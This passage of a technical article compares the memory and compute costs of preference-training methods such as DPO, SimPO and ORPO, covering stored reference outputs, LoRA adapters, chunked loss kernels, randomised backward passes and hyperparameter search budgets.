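Some losses need more than two numbers per pair. A method that compares the two models' full next-token distributions needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For 60,000 pairs of 300-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that would take about 9 TB at 2 bytes per probability. Storing only the log-probability of each token that appears in the responses would take 144 MB at 4 bytes per value. These per-token values also remain usable if responses are shortened, because cutting off the end doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens before it.

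### Adapters make the reference almost free in memory

Many developers train with LoRA, which adds matrices called adapters to the model. Switching the adapters off restores the starting model, so one copy of the weights can serve as both the trained model and the reference. Fireworks AI normally shares the weights this way for LoRA training, but runs the reference model in a separate program when training updates all the weights.

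A second copy would add proportionally much more memory when training adapters than in full training. Suppose the adapters have 1% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model. The frozen weights take 16 GB, and the adapters take about 1.3 GB with their gradients and optimizer data. Loading a separate reference model would raise the total from 17.3 GB to 33.3 GB. The claim that DPO needs twice the memory would then be nearly true, but switching the adapters off makes the second copy unnecessary.

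The forward pass still requires computation. LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so the backward pass needs only about 2N operations per token, and the training step needs about 4N. The reference model adds 2N, which is a third of the total, or a quarter with recomputation. Storing its outputs therefore saves a larger share of the computation than in full training, if the run makes more than one pass over the data.

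Developers also have to check whether SFT trained the same adapters that preference training uses, because switching them off would then remove the effects of SFT. They can avoid this by merging the SFT adapters into the weights before preference training or by keeping a frozen copy of them.

### Larger savings that keep the reference

Other changes to the software can save more memory than removing the reference model. At every position in a text, a language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. PyTorch's *peak performance minimized memory* gives an example with eight texts of 4,096 tokens each and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The scores take 16.8 GB, slightly more than the weights of an 8-billion-parameter reference model.

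Liger Kernel, an open-source set of GPU routines, computes the loss in small chunks to avoid holding all these scores in memory at once. The project's page reports memory reductions of up to 80% for its DPO, ORPO and SimPO routines. Hugging Face reports a 60% reduction when training with Liger Kernel, and 20% higher throughput on several GPUs. These are developers' headline figures, and an ordinary run may save less.

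TRL users can't combine Liger Kernel with stored reference outputs, and for a large vocabulary Liger Kernel may save more memory than storing the outputs. Ai2's program supports both.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar saving in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA and length-normalized DPO on eight accelerators with 32 GB of memory each, and ran the reference model during training. Computing vocabulary scores only for the response tokens, and not for the prompt or padding, cut peak memory by 38%, from 23.6 GB to 14.7 GB, and left the rewards unchanged.

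The arrangement of a batch changed peak memory by more than the 10% that Meng and colleagues saved by dropping the reference model. Processing the chosen and rejected responses together made each step 5% faster than the original way, but raised peak memory by 27%.

Wu and colleagues also found a way to save about as much time as dropping the reference model would. They run the forward pass on both responses but the backward pass on only one, chosen at random, and double its contribution to the gradient. The gradient is noisier but stays the same on average. By the same count as before, LoRA with recomputation takes about 8N per token with a reference model running alongside. Skipping the backward pass and recomputation for half the tokens saves 2N, the same as dropping the reference model.

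| | Training time, minutes | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first seed | 187.8 → 128.4 | 58.3% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, second seed | 187.0 → 131.0 | 58.3% → 57.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 211.0 → 142.0 | 44.9% → 44.6% |

The time saved was 30% to 33%, somewhat more than the 25% expected from the count. Accuracy fell by 0.25 to 0.45 points in all three comparisons. The tests included GSM8K and other reasoning benchmarks, so the models lost little capability with this method, at least in the case of these two models.

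Preference training also processes each prompt twice, once with each response, unless the software deliberately avoids it (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*). If a prompt has 500 tokens and each response has 250, the model processes 1,500 tokens. Processing the prompt only once would cut this by a third, to 1,000, and SimPO would benefit as much as DPO.

### The cost of finding good settings

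A method that uses less compute per run can still use more overall if it needs more runs. SimPO has two constants to choose, β and γ, while DPO has only β. Meng and colleagues list three values of β for DPO, 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, and four learning rates for every method. Trying every combination once would take 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

| | Runs | Cost per token of data |
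|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 12 | 96N |
| DPO with stored outputs | 12 | 74N |
| SimPO, full grid | 48 | 288N |
| SimPO, as many runs as DPO | 12 | 72N |

The full SimPO grid takes three times as much compute as the plain DPO search. Each SimPO run uses less compute than a plain DPO run, and the saving from 12 runs is enough for four more SimPO runs. If DPO shares stored outputs across the search, the saving from 12 runs isn't enough for even one more.

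Few developers need the full grid. Those who accept the ranges that Meng and colleagues found to work well might need no more runs than with DPO, especially since SimPO was less sensitive to its settings in Ahrabian and colleagues' grid search.

But published settings don't always give the published results. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* reports that the official SimPO code gave substantially different scores from those in the SimPO paper for most of the models. The damage to Llama 3 at a high learning rate also suggests that developers should use math tests as well as chat scores when searching for a learning rate. These extra tests also use compute, which the count above doesn't include.

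Methods that train a better reference model use more compute than either DPO or SimPO. With one pass in each round, Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide uses 6N per token to train the guide and 8N for the second round. The total, 14N, is more than twice what SimPO uses alone. Storing the guide's outputs doesn't reduce this total, because the second round uses each output only once.

### The SFT stage that ORPO can skip

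ORPO can save more compute than a reference model uses, because it can train a raw pretrained model without a separate SFT stage. Meng and colleagues trained their Base models with SFT on about 200,000 conversations, then with preference training on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 responses. If every conversation, and every response with its prompt, is L tokens long and each stage makes one pass, SFT takes 200,000 × 6N × L operations and the reference model's forward passes take 120,000 × 2N × L. Skipping SFT would then save five times as much compute as dropping the reference model.

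Only developers who start from a pretrained model can make this saving, because those who start from an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model have no SFT stage to skip. The one-stage version may also produce a weaker model, as it did on AlpacaEval 2 in the experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues.
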